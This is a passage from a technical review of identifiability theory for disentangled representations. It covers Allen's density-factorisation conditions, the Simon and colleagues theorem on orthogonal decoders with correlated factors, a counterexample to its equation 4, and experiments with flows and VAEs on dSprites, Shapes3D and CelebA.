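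The bound applies to near-isometries, but not to maps whose Jacobian has nearly orthogonal columns of different lengths. Buchholz and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such bounds could justify penalties like the IMA contrast, which training makes small but not exactly zero. Neither paper proves a bound for orthogonal coordinate maps, so these results do not show how closely the latents of a decoder with a small contrast match the true factors.

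## Factoring the data density along singular vectors, 2024 to 2026

Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, connected the geometry of a decoder to statistical independence by tracking how the decoder transforms the latent density. He argued that if the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal, the pushforward density splits into independent components, one for each latent coordinate, and he proposed this split as a definition of disentanglement. In April 2026 he revised the paper as *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, adding a condition on the singular values that the original argument needed but lacked, and replacing a conjecture about identifiability with a theorem.

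### Singular-vector paths and seams

The Jacobian at each latent vector z has right singular vectors v₁, …, v_d. If we start at some z and always move in the direction of v_i, we trace a curve in latent space, which Allen calls a singular-vector path:

dz/dt = v_i(z).

The decoder maps this path to a curve on the surface of images. By the chain rule, the image moves along it with velocity

dx/dt = J v_i = s_i u_i,

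so it follows the left singular vector u_i at speed s_i. Allen calls this curve a seam. In a blog post, Allen (2024), in *Disentangling Disentanglement*, describes the seams as a property of the data, which a model may or may not expose.

For the linear decoder A, with columns (3, 4) and (0, 5), v₁ is (1, 1)/√2 everywhere, so its path is a diagonal line in latent space and its seam is a straight line in the direction (1, 3). For the polar decoder, the paths are lines along which only r or only θ changes, and the seams are rays from the centre and circles around it. If we numbered the singular vectors by their singular values, the first path would switch from r to θ at r = 1. Allen instead numbers them at one point and extends the numbering continuously.

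### Splitting the density

The pushforward density is the latent density divided by the product of the singular values. If the latent coordinates are independent, it is therefore

p(g(z)) = p(z)/(s₁⋯s_d) = ∏ p_i(z_i)/s_i(z).

This factorisation holds for any invertible decoder with non-zero singular values, including spurious decoders, so it does not alone imply disentanglement. For A, we can write the density p₁(z₁)p₂(z₂)/15 as the product of p₁(z₁)/√45 and p₂(z₂)/√5. But √45 is the stretch along the diagonal (1, 1), where both coordinates change, so p₁(z₁)/√45 is not the density along either seam.

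Allen states two conditions that give each fraction a meaning:

- **C1:** the right singular vectors are the latent axes at almost every z, up to order and sign.
- **C2:** each singular value depends only on its own coordinate, so ∂s_i/∂z_j = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

C1 is axis alignment, or column orthogonality if one chooses V suitably where singular values are equal. It makes each singular-vector path a straight line on which only one coordinate changes. C2 makes the distance along seam i depend on z_i alone. We can then define a seam coordinate

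w_i = ∫ s_i(z_i) dz_i,

which measures that distance. Its density is f_i(w_i) = p_i(z_i)/s_i(z_i). For example, if z_i is a standard Gaussian and s_i = exp(z_i), then w_i = exp(z_i), which has a skewed, lognormal distribution. The w_i are independent of each other because each is a function of a different independent z_i.

### Disentanglement as a factorisation

Allen calls the pushforward density disentangled if it is a product of statistically independent one-dimensional densities,

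p(g(z)) = f₁(w₁)⋯f_d(w_d),

where f_i comes from passing p_i(z_i) through the decoder along a line on which only z_i changes. Redrawing z_i then changes only component i of the data. He proves that a density is disentangled in this sense exactly when the decoder satisfies C1 and C2 almost everywhere. The seam coordinates already show that the conditions are sufficient.

Allen argues for the converse from independence, on the grounds that only factor i can change along seam i. Hadamard's inequality also shows why C1 is necessary. When only z_i changes, the image moves at speed ‖c_i‖, where c_i is the i-th column of the Jacobian, so the one-dimensional density is p_i(z_i)/‖c_i‖. The product of these densities is p(z)/(‖c₁‖⋯‖c_d‖), whereas the true density is p(z) divided by the volume that the columns span. These are equal only if the columns are orthogonal. For A, the product is p(z)/25 and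 the true density is p(z)/15. The logarithm of the true density divided by the product, log(25/15) ≈ 0.51, is the IMA contrast.

Once C1 holds, ‖c_i‖ equals s_i. C2 is then necessary because, if s_i also changed with another coordinate z_j, the density along seam i would depend on which seam one was following and could not be a function of w_i alone.

### Polar coordinates satisfy C1 but not C2

The polar decoder has JᵀJ = diag(1, r²), so C1 holds, but C2 fails because the singular value for θ is r. The density is

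p(r) · p(θ)/r,

and the second fraction involves both coordinates. Stretching r and θ separately cannot remove this dependence.

Polar coordinates are therefore not disentangled by Allen's definition, even when r and θ are independent and move the ball in perpendicular directions. If the ball's position follows a round Gaussian, (x, y) satisfies C2 and (r, θ) does not, so by this definition x and y are the disentangled factors. This is correct only if the process that placed the ball used x and y, rather than an angle and a distance.

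The 2024 version of the paper omitted C2 and claimed that orthogonal columns were enough. The blog post gives the same argument. Allen writes the image in terms of the local left singular vectors, as Uᵀx, and treats the derivatives of Uᵀx with respect to z as the diagonal matrix S. This is correct if U is constant, but if U turns as z changes, its derivatives also contribute. For the polar decoder, Uᵀx is (r, 0) at every point, so its second entry does not change with θ, although the corresponding singular value is r.

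### The identifiability theorem

In 2024, Allen conjectured that a decoder with orthogonal columns "may well be unique" if the data came from such a decoder. The theorem in the revised paper makes stronger assumptions:

- The true and learned decoders are continuous, invertible on their image surfaces and differentiable almost everywhere, and both use a standard Gaussian prior.
- Both decoders satisfy C1 and C2.
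- They produce exactly the same density on exactly the same surface.
- At almost every point, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density along the surface (its Hessian) has distinct eigenvalues.

Under these assumptions, the learned decoder recovers the true independent components up to order and sign.

The proof uses the factorisation of the density. Its logarithm is a sum,

log p(x) = log f₁(w₁) + … + log f_d(w_d),

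so in seam coordinates its Hessian is diagonal, with entries (log f_i)″(w_i). The seam directions are therefore eigenvectors of the Hessian. The Hessian depends only on the density and the surface, which the two decoders share, and distinct eigenvalues make its eigenvectors unique. Both decoders must then have the same seams and the same density f_i along each one. Only one increasing function turns a standard Gaussian into f_i, namely the one that matches ranks, so the singular values agree as well. Since V is the identity for both decoders, their Jacobians are equal, up to order and sign.

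The short proof for linear ICA also relied on a diagonal matrix of second derivatives, but it could not handle two Gaussian factors because it first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction. Allen's proof keeps the original distances between images, so it can distinguish Gaussian components with different variances. For example, the linear decoder B, which has orthogonal columns, gives components with variances 45 and 5, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are −1/45 and −1/5. If the variances were equal, the eigenvalues would be equal too, and any rotation would fit.

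Some non-Gaussian components also violate the eigenvalue condition. Suppose the decoder turns each Gaussian latent into a uniform component, so that the data fill a rectangle. The log-density is constant inside the rectangle, so both eigenvalues are zero. Allen's theorem does not apply, although linear ICA can find the rectangle's sides.

The theorem and Allen's corollary for linear VAEs also use different criteria for recovery. The corollary allows a true decoder with non-orthogonal columns, such as A. A linear VAE then learns B, and Allen counts the model as identified because B has the same independent components along its left singular vectors. He argues that the data contain no information about V, which is true for Gaussian latents, but B's coordinates still mix those of A.

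### The exact covariance identity

The theorem assumes that the trained decoder satisfies C1 and C2. To explain why it might, Allen uses an identity that Opper and Archambeau published in 2009. It says that the inverse covariance of the best Gaussian posterior equals the average of minus the Hessian of log p(x, z) with respect to z. For a VAE with Gaussian noise of variance σ², this gives

Σ⁻¹ = I + E_q[JᵀJ − K]/(βσ²), with K = r₁H₁ + … + r_nH_n.

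Here Σ is the posterior covariance, r_ℓ is the reconstruction error x − g(z) at pixel ℓ, and H_ℓ is the matrix of that pixel's second derivatives with respect to the latents. The average is over the posterior q(z|x). For a linear decoder, K is zero and J is constant, so the identity reduces to the formula for probabilistic PCA. Kumar and Poole's earlier formula evaluates JᵀJ only at the encoder's mean and drops K.

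A one-dimensional example shows the effect of these approximations. Suppose the ball is always one metre from the centre, its angle has a standard Gaussian prior, and we observe it at angle zero with β = 1. Working out the average gives

1/v = 1 + exp(−v/2)/σ²,

where v is the posterior variance of the angle. If σ² = 1, the exact answer is about 0.57, whereas the approximate formula gives 0.50. If σ² = 0.01, the two answers are 0.00995 and 0.00990. The approximation improves as the posterior narrows because the circle is then closer to a straight line across the range of likely angles.

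### From the identity to C1 and C2

The identity is exact for the best unrestricted Gaussian posterior. A diagonal posterior only has to match the diagonal entries of the matrix on the right, so the encoder can reach its optimum even if the decoder's columns are not orthogonal, as with A. Any pressure towards orthogonality must come from training the decoder as well, because the ELBO rises if the off-diagonal entries disappear. Allen acknowledges that diagonal covariances do not necessarily imply orthogonal columns and says that VAE training searches for solutions with this property if they exist.

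Even if the off-diagonal entries of the average are zero, the Jacobian's columns need not be orthogonal at each point. For example, if a thin ellipse varies in position and rotation, the columns for horizontal and vertical position point in nearly opposite directions when it leans right, and in nearly the same direction when it leans equally far left. For an image of an upright ellipse, a posterior that gives equal weight to both tilts can average the dot products of these columns to zero. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ and K could also cancel each other. Allen excludes both kinds of cancellation by assuming that JᵀJ and K are each diagonal throughout a small region around the encoder's mean. He suggests that the looseness of the identity may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently, which he had listed as an open question in the blog post.

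A diagonal JᵀJ gives C1. The argument for C2 uses K. If the model reconstructs x well and z is close to the encoder's mean μ, then to first order the reconstruction error is

r ≈ −J(z − μ),

which is a combination of the left singular vectors. Allen requires K to be diagonal for every such error. He then writes J = US, which is possible because of C1, and differentiates:

Uᵀ ∂_jJ = Ω_j S + ∂_jS, where Ω_j = Uᵀ ∂_jU.

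The matrix Ω_j measures how the left singular vectors turn within the surface of images as z_j changes. It is skew-symmetric, so its diagonal is zero, whereas ∂_jS has non-zero entries only on the diagonal. If K is diagonal, only column j of their combined matrix can be non-zero. Ω_j must therefore be zero, and ∂s_j/∂z_j is the only derivative of a singular value with respect to z_j that can be non-zero, which is C2.

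But the identity contains only the average of K. The first-order error averages to zero because z − μ does, so to this order the average of K is zero whether or not C2 holds. For example, if the polar decoder's ball is at distance R and z has an angular error b, the off-diagonal entry of K is −R sin b. This is non-zero for most z, but a posterior centred on the true r and θ gives b and −b equal weight, so the entry averages to zero. Since JᵀJ is also diagonal, the polar decoder is compatible with a diagonal posterior under the exact identity, even though it violates C2.

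The limiting formula in *Embrace the Gap* supports the same conclusion, because the IMA contrast is zero for any decoder whose Jacobian has orthogonal columns. With little noise, the VAE objective therefore penalises violations of C1 but hardly distinguishes decoders that satisfy C2 from those that do not.

### β as noise variance

Dividing the β-VAE's objective by β leaves the best parameters unchanged and gives

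E_q[log p(x|z)]/β − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

For Gaussian noise, log p(x|z) is −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so dividing it by β has the same effect as replacing σ² with βσ². A β-VAE with β = 4 and noise variance 1 is thus equivalent to an ordinary VAE with noise variance 4, apart from the learning rate. Lucas and colleagues noted this equivalence earlier.

Allen extends the interpretation to the exponential family, which includes the Bernoulli distribution that many VAEs use for black-and-white images. Pixels in those images often have grey values between 0 and 1, which a Bernoulli variable cannot take, so Allen treats each one as an average of several black-or-white observations. Raising β then corresponds to averaging fewer observations, which makes the pixel noisier. For other distributions, the weighted likelihood may need renormalising, so the objective is not always a correct bound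 on the log-likelihood. This usually does not affect training.

This interpretation explains why a high β blurs images. With more noise, the posteriors of similar images overlap, and where they overlap the decoder has to output a weighted average of those images. Allen reproduces an experiment by Rezende and Viola in which the data lie on small circles. At β = 0.55, the model reconstructs the points accurately. As β increases, it maps nearby points to their average, then whole circles to their centres, and at β = 60 it maps every point to the centre of the data.

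A low β helps prevent posterior collapse, in which a VAE does not use its latents z. If the decoder can model enough noise, it may account for all the variation in the data without using z. When βσ² is smaller than the variance of the data, noise alone cannot account for that variation, so the latents have to carry some information.

Allen also uses the noise interpretation to explain why raising β can improve disentanglement. Raising β widens the posteriors, so the pressure towards orthogonality acts over larger regions of latent space. Where the posteriors overlap, the pressure from several images acts on the same Jacobian. But wider posteriors also make the approximations behind C1 and C2 less accurate, as the ball-on-a-circle example showed. The argument does not predict the best value of β.

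### Experiments with diagonal and full posteriors

Allen first compared the two kinds of posterior in linear VAEs, training each kind from five random starting points. Both kinds of VAE learned the data distribution, but only those with diagonal posteriors turned their latent axes towards the independent components, and they took noticeably longer to do this than to learn the distribution. With full posteriors, the axes stayed close to their random initial directions.

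He then trained VAEs on dSprites with diagonal and full posteriors, varying β and using five runs. To measure orthogonality, he divided each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ by the lengths of the two corresponding columns of J and averaged the absolute values. This gives 20/25 = 0.8 for A and zero for orthogonal columns. He applied the same measure to K, the term with second derivatives.

He measured disentanglement with an axis alignment score, computed from a table of the mutual information between each latent coordinate and each true factor. The score adds the largest entry in every row to the largest entry in every column, then divides by twice the sum of all entries. It is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor and each factor appears in only one coordinate, and 0.5 if two coordinates mix two factors evenly. Unlike MIG, the score also falls when one coordinate encodes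 several factors.

With diagonal posteriors, the Jacobian columns for the coordinates that the decoder used were closer to orthogonal than with full posteriors, as the theory predicts. Allen found the same trend on CelebA faces with the same architecture and training procedure. Diagonal posteriors sharply separated the coordinates that affected the image from those that did not, and more coordinates became active as β fell. With full posteriors, influence declined gradually from one coordinate to the next. At β = 4, single coordinates of the diagonal model changed the background shade, the direction of the face or the lighting more cleanly than those of the full model. Image quality was similar, so the diagonal restriction seems to have reoriented the latent space without making the fit much worse.

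The evidence for C1 is much stronger than the evidence for C2. On CelebA, JᵀJ had a visible diagonal pattern under diagonal posteriors, but K showed little clear structure. Allen suspects he needed more samples to estimate the second derivatives well. The weak pattern could also mean that training does little to enforce C2, as one would expect from the averaged identity. CelebA has no complete list of true factors, so the judgement that its coordinates are cleaner rests on looking at the images.

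Another test changed β during training. A constant β of 1 gave the best disentanglement but blurry images, while a constant β of 0.001 gave accurate reconstructions but poor disentanglement. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 gave good results on both. This suggests that the noisy early stage can establish an orientation that persists while the decoder learns finer detail.

### C1 and C2 require a flat surface

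Together, C1 and C2 mean that

JᵀJ = diag(s₁(z₁)², …, s_d(z_d)²).

Replacing each z_i with its seam coordinate w_i divides column i of the Jacobian by s_i. The columns then all have length 1 and remain orthogonal, so JᵀJ becomes the identity. Any decoder that satisfies both conditions is therefore a local isometry once we stretch each coordinate separately.

If the decoder has continuous second derivatives, the surface of images must then be flat, meaning that any small piece of it could be made by bending a sheet of paper without stretching it. Allen does not mention curvature in his theorem, but flatness follows from his proof, where he treats the seam coordinates as orthonormal and the seam directions as fixed within the surface when he takes second derivatives. The argument for C2 also implies flatness, because it makes Ω_j zero.

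A cylinder is flat in this sense, but no patch of a sphere is. On a sphere of radius 1, a circle with a radius of 0.5 measured along the surface has a circumference of about 3.01, compared with 3.14 on a flat sheet. A local isometry has to preserve both the radius and the circumference, so no latent coordinates on the patch can satisfy both C1 and C2. Latitude and longitude satisfy C1 but not C2, because a degree of longitude covers less distance near the poles.

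| Decoder | JᵀJ | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder A | [[25, 20], [20, 25]] | No | Yes |
| Linear decoder B | diag(45, 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Flat sheet rolled into a cylinder | diag(1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Polar coordinates | diag(1, r²) | Yes | No |
| Latitude φ and longitude on a sphere | diag(1, cos²φ) | Yes | No |

Even when the data lie on a flat surface, their density must also factorise. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a disc. Its set of positions is flat, so the seam coordinates would have to be perpendicular straight axes, up to rotation and shifts. The uniform distribution on a disc does not factorise along any such pair of axes, so these data have no disentangled description by Allen's definition, even though the polar coordinates r and θ are independent.

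Simple images can violate C2 as well. Take a white disc with narrow, soft edges on a dark background, and let its horizontal position, vertical position and radius r vary. A small movement changes only the pixels along the edge, whose length is proportional to r. Adding up the squared changes gives

JᵀJ ∝ diag(r, r, 2r).

The columns are orthogonal, but doubling the radius multiplies every singular value by √2, so the singular values for position depend on size. Choosing other coordinates would not help, because the surface is curved. If it were flat, the map from position and √2 times the radius to flat coordinates would be conformal with a scale factor proportional to √r, which Liouville's theorem does not allow. The shapes in dSprites have hard edges, but larger ones also have longer outlines, so the benchmark is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions of Allen's theorem exactly. Multiplying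 the disc's radius coordinate by √2 makes its decoder conformal, so the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues for conformal maps can cover a case that Allen's cannot.

Horan and colleagues had already proved identifiability for decoders that become local isometries once each factor is stretched separately, allowing an invertible matrix to mix the stretched factors. For smooth decoders, C1 and C2 describe the part of this class that needs no mixing matrix.

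The theorems differ in how they determine the remaining rotation. Horan and colleagues use linear ICA, which allows at most one Gaussian component but does not require a known latent distribution or orthogonal columns in the true decoder's Jacobian. Allen assumes a Gaussian prior and orthogonal columns, and uses the eigenvalues of the Hessian. His theorem can therefore handle several Gaussian components, provided their variances differ. A component stays Gaussian only if its singular value is constant, because a stretch that varies along the seam would change the shape of the distribution. Apart from technical conditions, Allen's theorem therefore adds only flat surfaces on which at least two coordinates have different constant singular values.

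## Orthogonality without statistical independence: the 2026 theorem

Allen's theorem, like the earlier ones for isometries and conformal maps, assumes that the factors are statistically independent. Simon and colleagues drop this assumption and define factors by column orthogonality alone, so the factors may be correlated.

The paper's main theorem is that such factors are identifiable, up to reordering and stretching each factor separately, if every combination of factor values can occur. A companion theorem covers independent factors. Both theorems also require a condition on the decoder at the edges of the latent domain and an unusual assumption (equation 4) about how the decoders in the model class relate to each other.

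### Why orthogonal columns are not enough

If the data have as many dimensions as there are factors, the decoder can be the identity map, x = z, whose Jacobian columns are orthogonal. If the latents may also have any distribution, we can give them the distribution of the data, and the model fits perfectly. The learned factors are then just the raw measurements, which in the lamp example are the sum and difference of the two brightnesses. Requiring the latents to be independent would exclude this solution, because the sum and difference are dependent.

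Simon and colleagues write dependent latents as z = φ(ε), where ε is independent noise and φ is a map with a triangular Jacobian, as in the Darmois construction. The Jacobian of the map from noise to data is then a matrix with orthogonal columns times a triangular one. They find it encouraging that the QR decomposition, which splits a matrix in this way, is unique up to signs. But this uniqueness applies to a single known map from noise to data, whereas the data determine only a distribution, which many such maps can produce.

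### Every combination must be possible

Instead of independence, Simon and colleagues require that stretching each coordinate separately can turn the latent domain into a cube. They compare the factors to sliders that can be set in any combination. Some combinations may be much rarer than others, but none may be impossible. In statistical terms, the copula (the joint distribution of the coordinates' ranks) must have full support.

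This excludes the identity map in the lamp example. The sum and difference of the brightnesses fill a diamond, because the difference has to be zero when the sum is at its maximum. Stretching the two coordinates separately cannot turn a diamond into a square.

The condition allows one factor to cause another, as long as every combination of their values occurs. It fails if the first factor completely determines the second, but holds if, for example, the second departs from its usual value 10% of the time.

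The domain must also be bounded. Suppose a ball's position on an unbounded plane has a correlated Gaussian distribution. The coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes can then occur in every combination, so the condition does not single out one pair. On a rectangular field, coordinates along straight perpendicular axes can occur in every combination only if the axes are parallel to the sides.

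Matthes and colleagues, who also define factors by their effects, place much weaker requirements on the latent domain. It must be an open region without holes that stays in one piece when any one factor is held fixed, such as the inside of a disc or diamond. Their conditions on the decoder, such as each factor affecting different pixels, distinguish the true axes near each point. Orthogonality can't do this because a square grid is still orthogonal after a rotation, so the shape of the domain has to provide the missing information.

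### From the corners to the interior

Suppose that two decoders, f and g, meet the conditions and fit the same data. The dictionary h = f⁻¹ ∘ g takes a latent vector u of g to the latent vector v of f that gives the same data point. Because the columns are orthogonal, each Jacobian is a matrix of perpendicular unit columns times a diagonal matrix of column lengths, J_f = Q_f D_f and J_g = Q_g D_g. The Jacobian of the dictionary is therefore

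J_h(u) = D_f(v)⁻¹ R(u) D_g(u), with R = Q_fᵀ Q_g.

The columns of Q_f and the columns of Q_g each form an orthonormal basis for the same tangent space, so R is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For example, if f uses Cartesian coordinates for the ball and g uses polar ones, then D_f is the identity, D_g is diag(1, r) and R is a rotation by θ.

The proof has to show that R is the same signed permutation everywhere. Each coordinate of v then depends on only one coordinate of u, which is what identifiability means. Stretching both latent domains into unit cubes changes the diagonal matrices but does not change R.

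With three factors, the proof goes as follows.

1. The dictionary maps faces of the cube to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. It is smooth and has an invertible Jacobian up to the boundary, so it cannot flatten an edge or a corner.
2. Suppose it maps the face u₁ = 0 to the face v₁ = 0. Changing u₂ or u₃ keeps the image on that face, so ∂v₁/∂u₂ and ∂v₁/∂u₃ are zero there. The corresponding entries of R must also be zero, which makes its first row (±1, 0, 0). Since R is orthogonal, its first column has the same form. R can still rotate the other two directions.
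3. An edge belongs to two faces, which determine two columns of R. The third column has to be perpendicular to both, so R is a signed permutation at every point of the edge. It cannot jump from one signed permutation to another, so it is constant along the edge.
4. Three edges meet at a corner, one in each coordinate direction. All the pure derivatives of R, which involve only one coordinate (∂R/∂u₁, ∂²R/∂u₁² and so on), are therefore zero there.
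5. If the mixed derivatives are zero as well, R is constant near the corner, because the decoders are analytic and R equals its power series. An analytic function that is constant in one region is constant throughout a connected domain.

For correlated factors, the proof uses only the shape of the latent domain, not how the data are distributed inside it.

### Equation 4

Step 5 requires the mixed derivatives to be zero, which the first four steps do not show. Suppose R rotates by an angle of u₁u₂ radians. The angle is zero along both edges that meet at the corner (0, 0), so all the pure derivatives are zero at that corner. But at (0.5, 0.5) the angle is 0.25 radians, so R is not constant.

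Simon and colleagues exclude this by assuming Equation 4, which applies to any two decoders in the model class related by a smooth change of latent coordinates. It requires the mixed derivatives of R to be zero at any point where all the pure derivatives are zero.

Without equation 4, the theorem for dependent factors is false, even for a ball on a square field. Let x and y run from 0 to 1, and define a new coordinate

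u₂ = y + 0.1 cos(πx) sin(πy).

The curves of constant u₂ run from the left side of the field to the right. The middle one climbs from a height of about 0.40 to about 0.60. The bottom and top sides are two of these curves, and all the curves meet the left and right sides at right angles. A second family of curves crosses the first at right angles, and u₁ is the position at which each curve in this second family leaves the bottom side. The left and right sides belong to the second family.

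Each curve in one family crosses each curve in the other exactly once, so u₁ and u₂ can occur in every combination. Their decoder is smooth and invertible, even beyond the edges of the field, and its Jacobian has orthogonal columns. It therefore meets every condition except equation 4, as does the decoder for x and y. Both descriptions exactly fit any distribution of the ball over the field, although u₁ and u₂ mix x and y. Replacing 0.1 with other small numbers gives infinitely many more such descriptions.

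The rotation between the straight grid and the wavy one is zero on all four sides and non-zero inside, so a class that satisfies equation 4 can contain the straight decoder or the wavy one, but not both. The straight decoder and its stretched versions form one such class, and the wavy decoder and its stretched versions form another. We cannot tell from the data which class to choose.

Simon and colleagues defend the assumption with the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They argue that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would be "a mechanism belonging to no factor", so the factors would not be separate mechanisms. They say they state the condition for pairs of decoders only for convenience, and that it ultimately concerns each decoder individually. In their view, how a decoder's column directions turn when factors vary one at a time should determine how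 they turn when factors vary together.

On the flat field, this individual version correctly rules out the wavy decoder, which violates it at the corners, and keeps the straight one. But if we roll the field into part of a cylinder, the column directions of both decoders turn whenever the ball moves around the curve. The pure derivatives are then never all zero, so the individual version imposes no constraint and both decoders satisfy it. The same is probably true for images, where moving a sprite continually changes which pixels brighten and darken.

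The wavy grid does not refute the companion theorem for independent factors, because a counterexample to that theorem would also need u₁ and u₂ to be independent. But the theorem's proof relies on equation 4 in the same way, so the conjecture of Buchholz and colleagues about "typical" decoders is still unproved unless equation 4 is assumed. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026, and there seem to be no public reviews or replies that discuss this assumption.

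Orthogonality is easier to use when other information has already identified some of the factors. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) divides the latents into content, which is shared between several domains of data, and style, which is specific to each domain. It assumes that the Jacobian columns for content are perpendicular to those for style, but columns within either group can meet at any angle. Once the content is known, the proof differentiates the data with respect to it and projects the result onto the style directions. Every other term vanishes, so the term for a learned style that changes with content must be zero too. The argument works at each point separately and needs neither corners nor mixed derivatives.

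### What the boundary condition excludes

Both theorems require the decoder to be smooth and invertible, with a full-rank Jacobian, on the closed cube, including its faces. Simon and colleagues explain that, under this condition, pushing one factor to the end of its range cannot cancel the effects of the others. The condition excludes the spurious polar-coordinate solutions of Buchholz and colleagues, which are not invertible on the faces.

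It also leaves some simple data with no admissible description. If the ball can be anywhere on a disc, x and y do not fill a box. The radius and angle do, but they fail at the centre, where every angle gives the same point. No other coordinates can work, because the decoder would have to map the four corners of a square to corners of the disc, and a disc has no corners. Polar coordinates are admissible on a quarter of a ring, such as the region one to two metres from the centre at angles from 0 to 90 degrees.

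The companion theorem for independent factors allows an unbounded latent domain but requires bounded data, so the decoder must compress extreme latent values. Linear ICA can recover unbounded factors, but a linear decoder would map them to unbounded data and violate the boundary condition. The theorem therefore does not fully generalise linear ICA, although Simon and colleagues present it as a nonlinear generalisation.

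They also offer a shorter proof for conformal decoders, which is not valid as it stands. They argue that independence makes the determinant of the dictionary's Jacobian equal to 1 after we stretch the coordinates separately, and that a conformal map with determinant 1 must be rigid. But stretching the coordinates by different amounts generally makes the dictionary non-conformal, so it need not be conformal and have determinant 1 at the same time. The proof by Buchholz and colleagues avoids this problem.

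For conformal decoders with at least three factors, Simon and colleagues extend the argument to domains that are not boxes. If we know the shape of the domain, the factors are identifiable up to the rotations and reflections that leave the shape unchanged. The exceptions are shapes that an inversion can map onto themselves, such as balls. In an experiment with a crescent that has this property, training produced two different solutions, as the theory predicts.

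### An experiment with 720 flows

To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows on synthetic data with three, six and nine factors. The factors were either independent and uniform or strongly dependent. To produce dependent factors, they passed Gaussian noise through an untrained flow, squeezed the result into a cube and typically replaced a quarter of the points with uniform ones, so that every combination of factor values was possible. Half of the true decoders were Möbius transformations. The other half combined Möbius transformations with polar, elliptic and parabolic coordinates and surfaces of revolution, which gave the Jacobian orthogonal columns of unequal length.

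In each setting, they trained 30 flows with the IMA contrast as a penalty and 30 without it, for a total of 720. For dependent factors, the flows also learned the latent distribution. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but only those trained with the penalty generally recovered the factors. They recovered dependent factors about as well as independent ones. With six independent factors, the average scores were as follows.

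| Model | MCC | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The results show that the penalty works on a wider range of decoders than the Möbius transformations Gresele and colleagues had mostly used. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the penalty enforces only orthogonality and nothing else in the training enforces equation 4. When the true decoder is a Möbius transformation, we can apply the wavy grid to two of its latent coordinates and keep the columns orthogonal, and a flexible latent distribution can absorb the change in density. Flows with dependent factors could therefore have fit the data exactly, with a penalty of zero, using the wrong factors. Since they mostly found the right ones, the network or its training is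 probably biased towards simpler solutions.

The proof also depends on corners where the flows probably had almost no training data. Each data set had 10,000 points. The expected number of points with every coordinate in the lowest or highest tenth of its range is 0.64 with six uniform factors and about 0.005 with nine.

Performance was worse with nine factors. Training sometimes stopped at a solution whose latent domain had folded onto itself, with orthogonal columns locally but a distorted shape overall. To prevent this, Simon and colleagues added a loss that penalises flows that send points near the edge of the domain outside the expected region. This loss uses some knowledge of the domain's shape, which is not normally available for real data, though they report that training can also succeed without it.

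### Orthogonal flows on photographs

Simon and colleagues computed the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images, and they describe a more efficient method as an open problem. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) use a method already known from work on small problems. For each image, they choose one Jacobian column at random and multiply the logarithm of its length by the number of columns. On average, this equals the sum of the logarithms for all columns, so the estimated penalty is unbiased. Training takes 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow, whatever the image size.

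They trained flows on CelebA faces reduced to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 2,352 latent coordinates. The true factors of these photographs are unknown, so they measured how many coordinates recurred when training started from a different random seed. They counted a coordinate as stable if the average squared cosine between its direction of change in the image and that of a coordinate in the other run was at least 0.5.

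Flows with the penalty had 121 stable coordinates on average after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500, while ordinary flows had none and four kinds of VAE had at most 16. Some coordinates changed the pose of the whole head, and others affected only a small area, for example by changing the direction of the eyes. The flows found the same features when the researchers shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so these features do not come from an architecture that treats neighbouring pixels as related.

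Orthogonality alone did not guarantee stability. A weak penalty removed most of the non-orthogonality but gave only four stable coordinates. Stability also depended on the architecture. The flow contained 12 trainable matrices that could mix all the coordinates, and holding all of them fixed reduced the number of stable coordinates from 47 to 3 in shorter training runs.

Stable coordinates also need not be the true factors, as in the linear example with decoder B. On data with known factors, the penalised flows did about as well as VAEs. Their best average DCI disentanglement score was 0.19 on dSprites, compared with 0.25 for the β-TCVAE, and 0.52 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.42. But their MIG on Shapes3D was at most 0.17, well below the AnnealedVAE's 0.35.

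Galperin and Köthe keep the prior independent. They conjecture that decoders whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns cannot then fit every data distribution, so they use a penalty instead of a strict constraint. Simon and colleagues allow dependent latents, which removes this limit because even the identity map then fits any data. But it also removes the information that independence provides about the factors.

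### Independence pressure in flows and VAEs

The failure of ordinary flows also helps to explain why VAEs disentangle. Many researchers have credited the VAE's independent prior, because the KL penalty in the ELBO includes the total correlation. Simon and colleagues point out that flows are under the same pressure. Let q(z) be the distribution of the encoded data. Because a flow is invertible, maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), and for an independent prior this equals

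KL(q(z) ‖ q₁(z₁)⋯q_d(z_d)) + Σ_j KL(q_j(z_j) ‖ p_j(z_j)).

The first term is the total correlation, and the second only adjusts the distribution of each coordinate. Training therefore directly pushes a flow's coordinates toward independence, yet ordinary flows mix the factors. Simon and colleagues conclude that, to separate the factors, VAEs also need the diagonal posterior, which favours orthogonal columns of the decoder Jacobian.

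To test this, they replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, which can represent correlations between coordinates, and left the rest of the model and the training procedure unchanged. The table shows the average and variation across ten random seeds. The β-VAE score comes from the lenient classifier test that Ramesh and colleagues also used.

| Data and score | Diagonal posterior | Flow posterior |
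|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DCI disentanglement | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| dSprites, MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
| dSprites, β-VAE score | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| Shapes3D, MIG | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Shapes3D, β-VAE score | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |

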